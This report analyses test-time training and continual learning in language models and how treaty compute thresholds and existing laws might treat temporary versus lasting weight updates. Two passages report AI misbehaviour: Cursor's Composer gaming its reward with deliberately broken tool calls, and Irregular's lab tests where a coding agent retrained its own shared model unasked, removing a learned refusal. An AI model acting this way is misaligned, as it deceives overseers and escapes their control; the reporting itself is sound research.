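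Ouyang and colleagues' method makes a temporary update without gradient descent. Before the model answers, the method solves a least-squares problem over the prompt (or the last 8,192 tokens of a long one) in a single calculation, adds the resulting delta to the weights, and removes it afterwards. A definition of training based only on gradient descent would exclude this update, even though it changes pretrained weights, and could include DeltaNet, which leaves them unchanged.

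### Where the line between fast and slow weights falls

These papers all separate fast weights, which apply only to the current text, from slow weights, which carry over between texts. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) gives the clearest definition, in which test-time memory is specific to one sequence and updated from the current input. The slow weights stay fixed during inference and determine how the memory changes.

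| System | What changes during reading | Starting point | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | Cache of keys and values | Empty | Every token |
| DeltaNet | Memory matrices | Zero | Every token |
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | Pretrained weights | Every 1,000 tokens |
| In-Place TTT | Last matrix of selected MLPs | Pretrained weights | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens |

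In DeltaNet, an inspector could tell fast weights from slow ones by where they sit in the model. That doesn't work for the last two rows, where the same matrix holds pretrained knowledge when a document begins and information from that document by the end. The matrix counts as "fast" because it later returns to its pretrained values. The distinction between fast and slow weights is therefore close to a persistence rule, though this is an inference, since none of these papers discusses treaties.

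Researchers use memory terms too loosely for a treaty to borrow them directly. Irie and Gershman call fast weights short-term memory. Tandon and colleagues call the updated weights long-term memory because they outlast the 8,000-token window, but "long-term" still means within a single text. Irie and Gershman note that the terms fit badly if a system also updates its slow weights at every step.

### Is every prompt already a weight update?

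A standard transformer can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Several researchers have argued that the model still behaves as though its weights had changed, which would make even ordinary inference a kind of training.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, supported this with a construction. They found weights for a linear attention layer that make it reproduce a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. A small case shows why this is possible. Suppose the prompt gives two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks about 3. A model with one weight, starting at zero, takes one gradient step on both examples with a learning rate of 0.2:

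weight = 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3

It then predicts 3 × 3 = 9. A linear attention layer can instead use the inputs 1 and 2 as keys, the outputs 3 and 6 as values, and 3 as the query. With the same factor of 0.2, its output is

0.2 × (3 × (1 × 3) + 6 × (2 × 3)) = 9

The layer has the same answer without ever computing the weight.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extended the claim to standard attention. Let a be what the attention layer passes on for the current token when there is no prompt before it, and let δ be what the prompt adds. The first matrix of the MLP, W, then produces W(a + δ). Now remove the prompt and change W by

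ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the changed matrix gives the same result, (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ. The prompt therefore has exactly the same effect on this token as a particular change to the weights. Dherin and colleagues tested a fuller version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. The implicit weight changes also pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

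There are good reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Dherin and colleagues state that the weight change is "never performed on the hardware". The change also differs from token to token, so in general no single change to the weights can exactly replace a prompt. They describe the changes as gradient descent on a certain loss, but concede that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way.

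Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to the broader claim that in-context learning and gradient descent are equivalent. They consider such claims too strong for real models, since showing that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces them. They also argue that the order of the examples affects in-context learning, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends Dherin and colleagues' formula to other positions in the text, but leaves the study of models trained on language to future work.

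The equivalence has limited importance for a treaty, because if implicit updates counted as training, every prompt to every transformer would be training, and the word would no longer distinguish training from inference. A workable rule has to concern numbers that a computer actually writes. Even then, if Qwen3.5's memory matrices counted as weights, a rule covering every change to weights would count the model's ordinary reading as training. A rule covering only lasting changes would not, provided that the matrices return to zero before the next use.

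### When someone saves the session

The proviso matters because working memory is data that an operator can save. Suppose a company has a model read a 100,000-token product manual, saves the cache, and loads it whenever a customer asks a question. The saved cache might serve thousands of people for a year. It is stored and affects later, separate uses, but a persistence rule wouldn't apply because it contains no weights. That seems reasonable, since putting the manual into each customer's prompt would produce the same cache, only more slowly.

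If the company switches to a hybrid model like Qwen3.5, the saved session contains the cache from the full-attention layers and the memory matrices from the other layers. On a literal reading, the matrices are weights that the system updated from data, so saving them is a lasting update. Changing the architecture would therefore turn a product that was only inference into one that is partly training. With linear attention, an operator could save either the list of keys and values or the matrix Σvkᵀ computed from it. A rule about weights might cover only the matrix, even though both would give identical answers to every later query.

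One argument for leniency is that small memory matrices hold rather little, so a saved state is a poor substitute for a training run. Kim and Kothari tested a DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion weights on questions about facts scattered through long, distracting texts. When the texts were around 8,000 tokens long, the model answered 4.8% of the questions correctly after ordinary further training and 9.6% after training designed to improve its memory.

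The argument is weaker for TTT-E2E, where the saved state would be tens of millions of altered weights. In Tandon and colleagues' tests, updating six of the model's 24 layers was enough to keep up with full attention on long texts, but updating one or three was not, which suggests that larger memories retain more useful information. With In-Place TTT, the saved matrices could directly replace the originals to give a complete model in the same format as any fine-tuned one, so there is no clear reason for a persistence rule to treat it differently from fine-tuning.

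Caches can also become weights. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single matrix that best matched the token-by-token weight changes implied by a prompt across a set of sample queries. They call the resulting fixed weight update a thought patch. With up to 100 samples, the patch came close to reproducing the prompt's effect on new queries. They tested it only on a one-layer transformer doing regression, so it may not work nearly as well for large language models. If it does, an operator could turn a prompt into a lasting update without running a conventional training program.

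To quiz a model during training, Kim and Kothari use what they call a disposable branch, a copy of the session that the system discards after the model answers. The main session continues unaffected. A company could run a service the same way, with 1,000 customers each talking to a temporary branch while the main session keeps reading and updating its fast weights. Evidence that the company had discarded every branch would not show what had happened to the main session.

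That main session might never end. The delta rule works equally well if S never returns to zero, and Tandon and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which leaving out the reset gave a much larger improvement. If an operator fed every customer's queries into one endless session, the system would work like version B of the hypothetical assistant. But the altered weights might exist only in the chips' working memory, in which case an inspector who searched the disks for saved weights would find only the base model.

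## How do AI systems keep what they learn in use?

Version B of the hypothetical assistant keeps its altered weights from one query to the next, which makes it a simple case of continual learning. Continual learning is harder than test-time training in one respect, because a lasting update has to help with later work without damaging the model's existing abilities.

*Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a September 2026 newsletter article from Gradient Flow, counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of continual learning. The main reason it gives is maintenance, because when a model's weights stay fixed, a user's correction usually repairs one incident and the same kind of mistake comes back later. Cost also matters, since a company that puts its documents in every prompt pays to process the same text each time.

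### One shared model, retrained many times a day

Tab is a model in the code editor Cursor. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and displays it if its confidence is high enough. The programmer can accept the prediction by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company behind Cursor trains the model on programmers' reactions to its predictions.

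In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p, the chance that the suggestion is right, is above 25%, so training for a higher reward teaches the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

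The gradient calculation is valid only for suggestions that the current weights produced, so after each update Cursor has to release the new weights to its users and collect their reactions before it can compute the next update. A cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so each cycle could draw on roughly 25 to 33 million.

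The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model improved mostly by making fewer bad ones.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new checkpoint for regressions before releasing it. The gains were modest. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often.

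Composer also learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so the model began to produce broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and corrected the training.

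These updates are clearly lasting by reach, accumulation and recoverability, even though each checkpoint may serve users for only a few hours. Each update also takes little compute. If Composer used 30 billion weights for each token and trained on 3 billion tokens per cycle (figures chosen only for illustration), one cycle would take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the level at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring a training run. At one cycle every five hours, the total would reach that level in about four days.

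### An adapter for each customer

A provider can also leave the base model unchanged and train a separate adapter for each customer. It stores the adapter and loads it onto the base model whenever that customer sends a query. Google's cloud service Vertex AI, for example, lets customers tune Gemini models with low-rank adapters. A single round of tuning is ordinary fine-tuning. The process becomes continual learning if further rounds keep training on the customer's new data.

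In this arrangement the base weights never change, so an inspector who compared them with the declared checkpoint would find no difference. What the system has learned in use is stored in many small adapter files. Wilf-Townsend thinks AI companies may host the individual versions centrally, but that these may also end up on users' own computers or on servers the users select. With central hosting, the provider could give an inspector a complete list of adapters, but if users kept them elsewhere, probably nobody could.

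Adapters have the advantage that an operator can remove them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts a document that a model looks up, which its operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. A stored adapter falls between the two. The operator can discard the whole adapter, but the customer loses every useful lesson along with the harmful one.

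### A model that writes its own lessons

A single new document gives a model far less to learn from than the enormous amount of feedback Tab's users supply, and training directly on the document's text works badly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) proposes SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training material.

The model first reads a passage and lists its implications, including restatements and conclusions that the passage doesn't spell out. The system trains an adapter on this list, called the self-edit, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing the text.

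SEAL uses reinforcement learning to teach the model which self-edits work. In each of two rounds, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. SEAL trains an adapter on each self-edit three times, with different random seeds, and scores the adapted model's answers. It then keeps the best self-edit for each passage and trains the model to write more like it. Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-weight model, using passages from a standard reading-comprehension dataset.

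| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After its two rounds of practice, the model wrote slightly better material for itself than the much stronger GPT-4.1 wrote for it. But the practice required questions with known answers, which most new documents don't come with. It was also slow, because training and testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds.

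Zweiger and colleagues also let a smaller model choose its own settings for test-time training on ARC puzzles, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Its success rate rose from 20% before reinforcement learning to 72.5% after it. However, they tested only eight puzzles, selected because they could be solved with good settings, and the best settings chosen by humans solved all eight.

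### Parts that learn at different speeds

Cursor updates all of Composer's weights on one schedule. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) proposes a model whose parts update on different schedules. The paper compares existing language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. It describes a transformer's attention, which responds to every token, as having an update frequency of infinity, and its MLPs, which don't change after training, as having a frequency of zero. The proposed model adds parts that update at frequencies in between.

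A continuum memory system replaces the usual MLPs with several that update at different rates. One might change every thousand tokens, another every hundred thousand and a third every ten million. The fast ones adapt quickly but hold information only briefly, while the slow ones keep it longer. When a fast MLP loses information, the model can recover some of it from the others. The Hope model combines this memory with a component that learns its own update rule. Its reported results are promising on tests that include learning a new language and answering questions about a new body of text.

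Behrouz and colleagues also argue that developers should stop separating a training phase from a test phase. In their view, even the original training is a kind of in-context learning, with the whole training dataset as the context. A model built this way might have no natural point for a reset. A persistence rule would then need a numerical cutoff, such as a maximum number of tokens or days, and some parts of the model would probably fall on each side of the cutoff.

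### Catastrophic forgetting

The two-weight network shows why lasting updates can do damage. It starts with weights (2, 1) and trains on the first query, with the input (1, 3) and the right answer 4, until it gets that answer. This changes the weights to (1.9, 0.7). It then trains on the second query, with the input (2, 1) and the right answer 3, until it gets that one too, at (1.3, 0.4). But its answer to the first query is now 1.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.5. Before any training it was 5, so the error on the first query has grown from 1 to 1.5, even though training succeeded on each query in turn.

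Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. The weights (1, 1) answer both queries correctly, so a lack of capacity isn't the cause here. Alternating between the two queries during training would reach those weights, but training on the second query alone doesn't. Mixing old examples into new training in this way is a standard remedy called replay.

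Large models can lose almost all of an earlier skill when they are trained on a new task. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports an experiment with a Mistral language model that initially scored 100% on a coding task. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new task, it scored 92.40% on the new task but only 5.43% on the old one. With replay, which mixes old data into the new training, it scored 93.80% on the new task and 97.83% on the old. On separate tests that required a strict response format, accuracy on the old task was 3.65% without replay and 73.96% with it. Replay requires the operator to keep old data, which could be a problem if the data are customers' private queries.

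### Do successive small updates add up?

Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a stream of passages, updating the model after each one and then retesting it on all the earlier ones. Over eight updates, accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. Learning many passages in one batch seems to be less of a problem. The score for 200 passages together was only 3.2 points below the score for one, although the batch had five self-edits per passage. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the decline over successive updates to SEAL not checking updates before they take effect. It adds a gate that tests each update and rejects or shrinks those that would erase too much.

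*TRACE* (2026) compares models trained on mathematics, medicine and code one after another with models trained on all three together. Training on one subject at a time gave an average score about 3 to 9 points lower in four of five comparisons, and nearly the same score in the fifth.

Forgetting tends to be milder when a model trains on its own output, as Tab and Composer do. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this without rewards, using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question with an expert's worked answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each word towards the teacher's.

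A worked answer in the prompt makes the teacher much more accurate. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the examples without one and all of them with one. The teacher still stayed fairly close to the original model, differing from it about half as much, by a standard measure of the difference between two models' outputs, as a model fine-tuned directly on the experts' answers. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it began losing each skill as soon as training on the next one started.

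That success doesn't hold for every sequence of tasks. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with self-distillation lost 20 points on financial questions when it went on to learn science, while a version of the paper's own method lost none. Reinforcement learning has produced some of the best results. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), models that control robots learned one task after another through reinforcement learning and lost less than 2% on earlier tasks, and adding replay did not improve the results.

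Most of these experiments involve only two to eight updates, so they provide little direct evidence about what happens over thousands. Cursor's series of updates is much longer, and Tab did improve. But Tab does the same narrow job for everyone, and Cursor's account doesn't cover whether it lost any older abilities. Small updates can evidently build up capability when they all serve similar work, or when the developer takes precautions against forgetting. An assistant that took plain gradient steps on a random mix of queries might well get worse. Since the precautions are improving quickly, a treaty probably shouldn't assume that forgetting will keep lasting updates weak.

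### Do frontier models learn in deployment?

No leading AI company is known to offer a general-purpose model whose weights change through everyday use. Wilf-Townsend found none in December 2025, and Shenfeld and colleagues described deployed systems as static in January 2026. In September 2026, Gradient Flow reported that learning still largely stops at deployment. Companies may later use conversations to train their next model, but this is ordinary training.

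Gradient Flow argues that, besides solving the technical problems, companies must work out how to handle privacy, poisoned data and auditing, and how to undo a bad update, before they let a model change itself routinely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that frozen weights also protect the public, because malicious users could otherwise teach a shared model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training. Gradient Flow expects routine weight updates to appear first in high-volume work with clear feedback, and Cursor's products fit that description.

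Many systems keep what they learn as text, with the model writing notes in one session and reading them in another. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. According to the post, a note for a later session does the same job as the summary a model writes when a long session fills its context window, and AI companies already train models to write good summaries. If written memory works well enough, much of what AI systems learn in use could remain outside a rule about weights.

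### An agent that retrained its own model

A lasting update can also happen without anyone asking for it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the security company Irregular, describes controlled experiments in which one openly available model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain-language requests into a made-up query language, but it initially got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training.

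The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix to make in the application's code. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

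Irregular also demonstrated two side effects. An updated model could learn sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source, and retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. These were laboratory tests in which the agent had every tool it needed, so they don't measure how often this happens in real companies. However, they show that an operator could honestly say it had ordered no lasting updates and still be running an altered model.

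### Between temporary and lasting

A session that runs for weeks, for example, is hard to classify even with full knowledge of what the operator did. Suppose an agent uses TTT-E2E, which takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens, and works on a software project for three weeks at 50 tokens per second. It would process about 90 million tokens and take about 90,000 gradient steps, nine times as many as the hypothetical assistant took for its 1,000 queries. If the operator reset the weights at the end of the project, those steps could all count as a single temporary update. In the same three weeks, Cursor could release about 100 versions of Composer, each of which would be a lasting update.

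Nobody has shown that such a session would keep learning anything useful. The longest texts in published tests of TTT-E2E were about 700 times shorter. Errors may also build up when a system learns from its own guesses, and Hou and colleagues list a test procedure that measures this buildup on a stream of changing data.

An adapter shared across a family of related tasks raises a different difficulty, because it is unclear what counts as one task. Operators have a reason to share adapters, since sharing improved results on BIG-Bench Hard. An insurer might train an adapter on Monday's claims, use it on similar claims for the rest of the month and then delete it. That work could count as one task or several hundred. The same choice arises in SkillFlow, a benchmark that Hou and colleagues describe, which contains 166 tasks in 20 families. Its agents store their skills outside the weights, but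 a system that adapted its weights on the same benchmark could reset them after each task or after each family, and either schedule would fit a reasonable definition of a task.

SEAL's practice rounds also combine temporary and lasting updates. Over two rounds, the system trained about 1,500 temporary adapters and tested each one. It used the scores to choose which self-edits the model should learn to imitate, and that learning was lasting. An operator could delete all the adapters and the model would still be better at teaching itself.

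## How would a treaty rule limited to lasting updates be worded?

SEAL trains about 1,500 temporary adapters to produce one lasting improvement, and a treaty on training would have to specify how much of that work counts. The most detailed treaty text so far, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, defines training without regard to whether an update lasts. A rule limited to lasting updates would have to change either that definition or how the treaty adds up computation.

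### What the MIRI draft counts as training

Scher and colleagues define a training run so broadly that the definition would probably cover even Ouyang and colleagues' least-squares update, which involves no gradient descent. The draft's separate definition of frontier AI methods leaves out any that don't change a trained model's parameters, so it doesn't cover prompting.

One of the definition's examples is large hyperparameter searches that update parameters. In such a search, a developer trains many copies of a model with different settings, such as learning rates, to find which work best. Most of the copies are of no further use, so the draft already seems to count some discarded updates as training.

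Its thresholds depend on how much computation a run uses, and on whether the run comes after a model's initial training:

| Computation in one run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it is post-training | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training means any run after a model's initial training, so it would include test-time training on a released model. The effective ceiling for such a model is therefore 10^23 FLOP. According to the notes to the draft, this limit is aimed at a narrower group, the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

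The numbers have not changed since the draft first appeared. Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference version keeps the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24, and MIRI's 2026 summary repeats all three. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes them as a best guess. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so the team chose limits well below the frontier. The team also concedes that the effect of computation on capability is much less certain for post-training and inference, both of which temporary updates involve, than for initial training.

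Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, the operator must submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they can allow only techniques on an official list. A version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a training run the same way in its Article II, but has an easier approval procedure. Under its Article IV, a run may go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

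Neither procedure suits a model that trains while answering. It trains on its users' queries, which the operator can't submit before the users write them. This would be a serious problem if the queries counted together as one run, but not if each counted as its own run, since runs that small need no approval.

Getting this wrong could bring severe penalties, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. States may respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, in extreme cases, with cyber or military action.

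### Two million small updates

Suppose the hypothetical assistant has 8 billion weights and trains once on each query, which contains 100,000 tokens. By the usual approximation of 6 operations per weight per token, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give, one query costs

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^5 = 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP

That is about a two-millionth of the level at which monitoring begins. If each query counts as a separate run, the assistant never reaches a threshold, however many people use it. If all the queries count as one run, it reaches the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP after about 2.1 million queries and the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP after about 21 million. At a million such queries a day, the service would need approval after about two days and would break the post-training ban after about three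 weeks.

The details of the method can change these figures severalfold. Ten passes over each query instead of one would lower the monitoring threshold to about 210,000 queries. Training only a small adapter would raise it to about 3.1 million, because not computing gradients for the frozen weights saves about a third of the arithmetic. For reinforcement learning, the figures also depend on whether generating the model's attempts counts as training computation. The MIRI draft doesn't specify this, and MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities.

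More importantly, neither way of counting suits both versions of the assistant. Adding the queries together makes sense for version B, which carries its weights forward, because after 2.1 million queries the model has had 10^22 FLOP of extra training. Version A resets after each query, so no set of weights ever gets more than one query's worth of extra training, yet adding the queries together would make the service illegal within a month. Counting each query separately works for version A, but it would let the operator of version B carry out a training run of any size without telling anyone.

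The draft doesn't clearly settle which count applies. Version B looks like a single continuous process that optimizes one AI's parameters. Version A could also be a single process, since one program does all the updating and the hyperparameter example shows that a run can include many separate copies. But it is equally plausible that each reset ends one process and the next query begins another. Neither the definitions nor the article on training specifies when successive runs on the same model are counted together.

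Another article restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The restriction might stop a developer who deliberately splits a large training run into small ones, but it probably wouldn't apply to a company like Cursor, which updates its models every few hours because it wants fresh feedback.

### How existing laws treat models that change

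Domestic regulators have already dealt with models that change, mostly for product safety. Their rules don't use persistence as a test, but some come close.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk AI system such as one that screens job applicants. A system that undergoes a substantial modification counts as new and needs another assessment. Under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, changes that a system makes by learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

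This test depends on whether somebody foresaw the change, so a lasting update can pass it. The Centre on Regulation in Europe's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives examples where the test may be hard to apply. In one, a retailer's HR department regularly retrains a hiring system on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy might shift slightly between demographic groups. In another, a vendor recalibrates a hospital's software for scoring patients' risk before surgery, following a plan it declared in advance. The update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. However, a separate alarm system on the wards bases its thresholds on those scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

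The centre, CERRE, also points out that the original assessment becomes the baseline for judging every later change, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define it. A treaty that exempted pre-approved updates would create the same incentive, and operators would probably seek approval for the widest range of updates they could. The EU has little practical experience of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, as part of a deal that, according to CERRE, delays compliance with the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

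For general-purpose models, the European Commission uses computation instead. If the original provider keeps developing a model, before or after release, it remains the same model and the provider's obligations continue. If another company modifies it, that company normally takes on a provider's obligations only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the provider trained the 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, a third would be 5 trillion tokens, or 50 million of the assistant's queries. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to reach the limit only in exceptional circumstances.

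The guidelines also cover what counts as training computation, a question closely related to the problem of discarded updates. As a general rule, they say providers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to parameter updates. But the passage of the Act that the guidelines interpret refers to activities before deployment, so it is unclear whether updates during use count.

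Discarded work seems to count when it shapes the model that the developer keeps. If a developer generates 100 training samples and uses only the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Failed experiments in generating data needn't count if the developer throws away the results and only people learn from them.

A treaty could apply the same principle to temporary updates. Version A's updates wouldn't count, since each one affects only one answer. SEAL's practice adapters arguably would count, because their scores determine what the model learns permanently. An operator could object that the adapters only serve to score the model's work, like the reward models that the guidelines exempt. The guidelines don't discuss temporary updates, so applying the principle to them is an inference.

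A 2019 discussion paper on medical software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms, which give the same result whenever they receive the same input, from adaptive ones, which change with use. This distinction fits the assistant well. Apart from any deliberate randomness, version A is locked, because its answer to one query doesn't depend on any earlier query, even though its weights change during every query. Version B is adaptive. The distinction therefore works as a persistence rule based on behaviour and doesn't require a definition of a weight. Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved together with a device, so that they don't need new approval for each change within the plan.

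California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. This requirement works well for occasional releases, but if a model changes slightly every few hours, it is harder to say when it has been substantially modified.

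### The finished-product assumption

Wilf-Townsend argues that this difficulty is general, because much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product with fixed abilities. Rules that use training computation as a proxy for capability assume that the important training is over by release, and so do audits. An audit might find that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but months of work at a pharmaceutical company could then add that ability. A user could also gradually weaken the developer's safeguards without meaning to.

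Some regulatory scholars would rather regulate AI companies than individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken that approach as well, because important changes would come from a company's users rather than the company. In one example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software firm adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use slowly makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the problem but understands the model least of the three. A treaty would partly avoid the question of who is liable by holding each state responsible for everyone in its territory, but the state would still have to find out that the model had changed.

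One possible response in Wilf-Townsend's article is to regulate how developers allow their models to change. A persistence rule would do this. If a model always returns to its base weights, an audit of those weights and of the update procedure still describes the product that people use. The article's argument therefore gives some support to treating lasting updates more strictly than temporary ones, although it uses "test-time training" as another name for continual learning. Wilf-Townsend also acknowledges that continual learning might never arrive, or might amount to little more than a better memory.

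### Four illustrative drafts

The wordings below are illustrations, not published proposals. Each would modify the MIRI draft's definition of a training run or its method of counting.

| Basis | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Duration | An update is not training if the operator restores the base weights within 24 hours of first departing from them. |
| Reuse | An update is not training if the operator uses the updated weights only for the task whose data produced them. |
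| Recoverability | An update is not training if, after the reset, the operator holds nothing from which anyone could restore or recompute the updated weights. |
| Cumulative compute | The thresholds apply to all the computation that separates a set of weights from the base weights, including any updates merged into it. A reset returns this total to zero. |

Four cases show where they differ. In the first, the assistant resets after every query, as version A does. In the second, an agent updates its weights throughout a month-long project and then resets. In the third, a provider keeps a personal adapter for each user. In the fourth, a company saves the cache from a long product manual and loads it for every customer.

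| Draft | Reset after every query | Month-long session | Per-user adapter | Saved cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Exempt | Training | Training | Training only if it contains weights |
| Reuse | Exempt | Exempt if the project is one task | Training | Training only if it contains weights |
| Recoverability | Exempt only if the operator also deletes the queries | Exempt only if the operator also deletes backups and inputs | Training | Training only if it contains weights |
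| Cumulative compute | Far below any threshold | Far below any threshold | Far below any threshold for each user | Far below any threshold |

The duration draft is the easiest to understand, but time is a poor measure of how much training has happened. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 of them would pass the post-training limit of 10^23 in about 17 minutes. An operator could then use the resulting model for the rest of the day and reset it, and under this rule no training would have occurred. But if a slow agent took small steps for two days, every step would count. The phrase "first departing from them" is also essential. If the 24 hours began again with each update, version B would be exempt forever, since none of its exact states lasts more than a few seconds.

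A rule based on reuse comes closer to the reason for caring about persistence, which is that an update made for one purpose can affect others. Its scope would depend on how the treaty defines a task. If an agent spends a month on one instruction from one customer, it seems reasonable to call that a single task. But an operator could also call "answering customers' questions" a task, which would exempt version B completely. A treaty could define a task as work that one user requests in one instruction. It could instead limit use of an update to the user who supplied the data, which would exempt personal adapters. That might be acceptable for individuals, but a company or government department with 100,000 employees could also count as one user.

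Under the recoverability draft, deleting the adapter isn't enough, because an operator with the right records could recompute it. Those records include the query, and most chat services store their users' conversations, so even version A would fail if its operator ran such a service. The draft could also make verification harder, because inspectors who want to repeat a computation need the records that operators would have to destroy. A weaker wording could require only that the operator keep no copy of the updated weights or the delta. Version A would then pass, but so would an operator that planned to recompute the most useful updates later.

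During the month-long session, an operator would normally save backups in case a machine failed, and each backup would contain the updated weights. The weights would therefore stay recoverable, and the session could become exempt only at the end, once the operator had deleted the backups along with everything else.

The cumulative compute draft doesn't need to define a task or set a time limit. Version A's total goes back to zero after each query, while version B's keeps growing until it reaches the monitoring threshold. If the agent in the month-long session uses a model with 8 billion weights and processes 50 tokens per second, it trains on about 130 million tokens, which takes around 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the monitoring threshold.

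This draft would allow a large amount of training on personal adapters without approval, but it would restrict merging them. Someone who sends ten of the long queries a day would need about 570 years to bring one adapter to 10^22 FLOP. A provider with a million such users would perform 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP of training every day, and none of it would need approval. This may be reasonable while the adapters stay separate, because no single model benefits from all that training. If the provider merged one day's adapters into a shared model, the full 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP would count toward that model, and it would need approval. Merging adapters that held a little over two days of training would be illegal. The clause on merging follows the European Commission's guidelines, which count the computation behind every set of weights that a developer combines.

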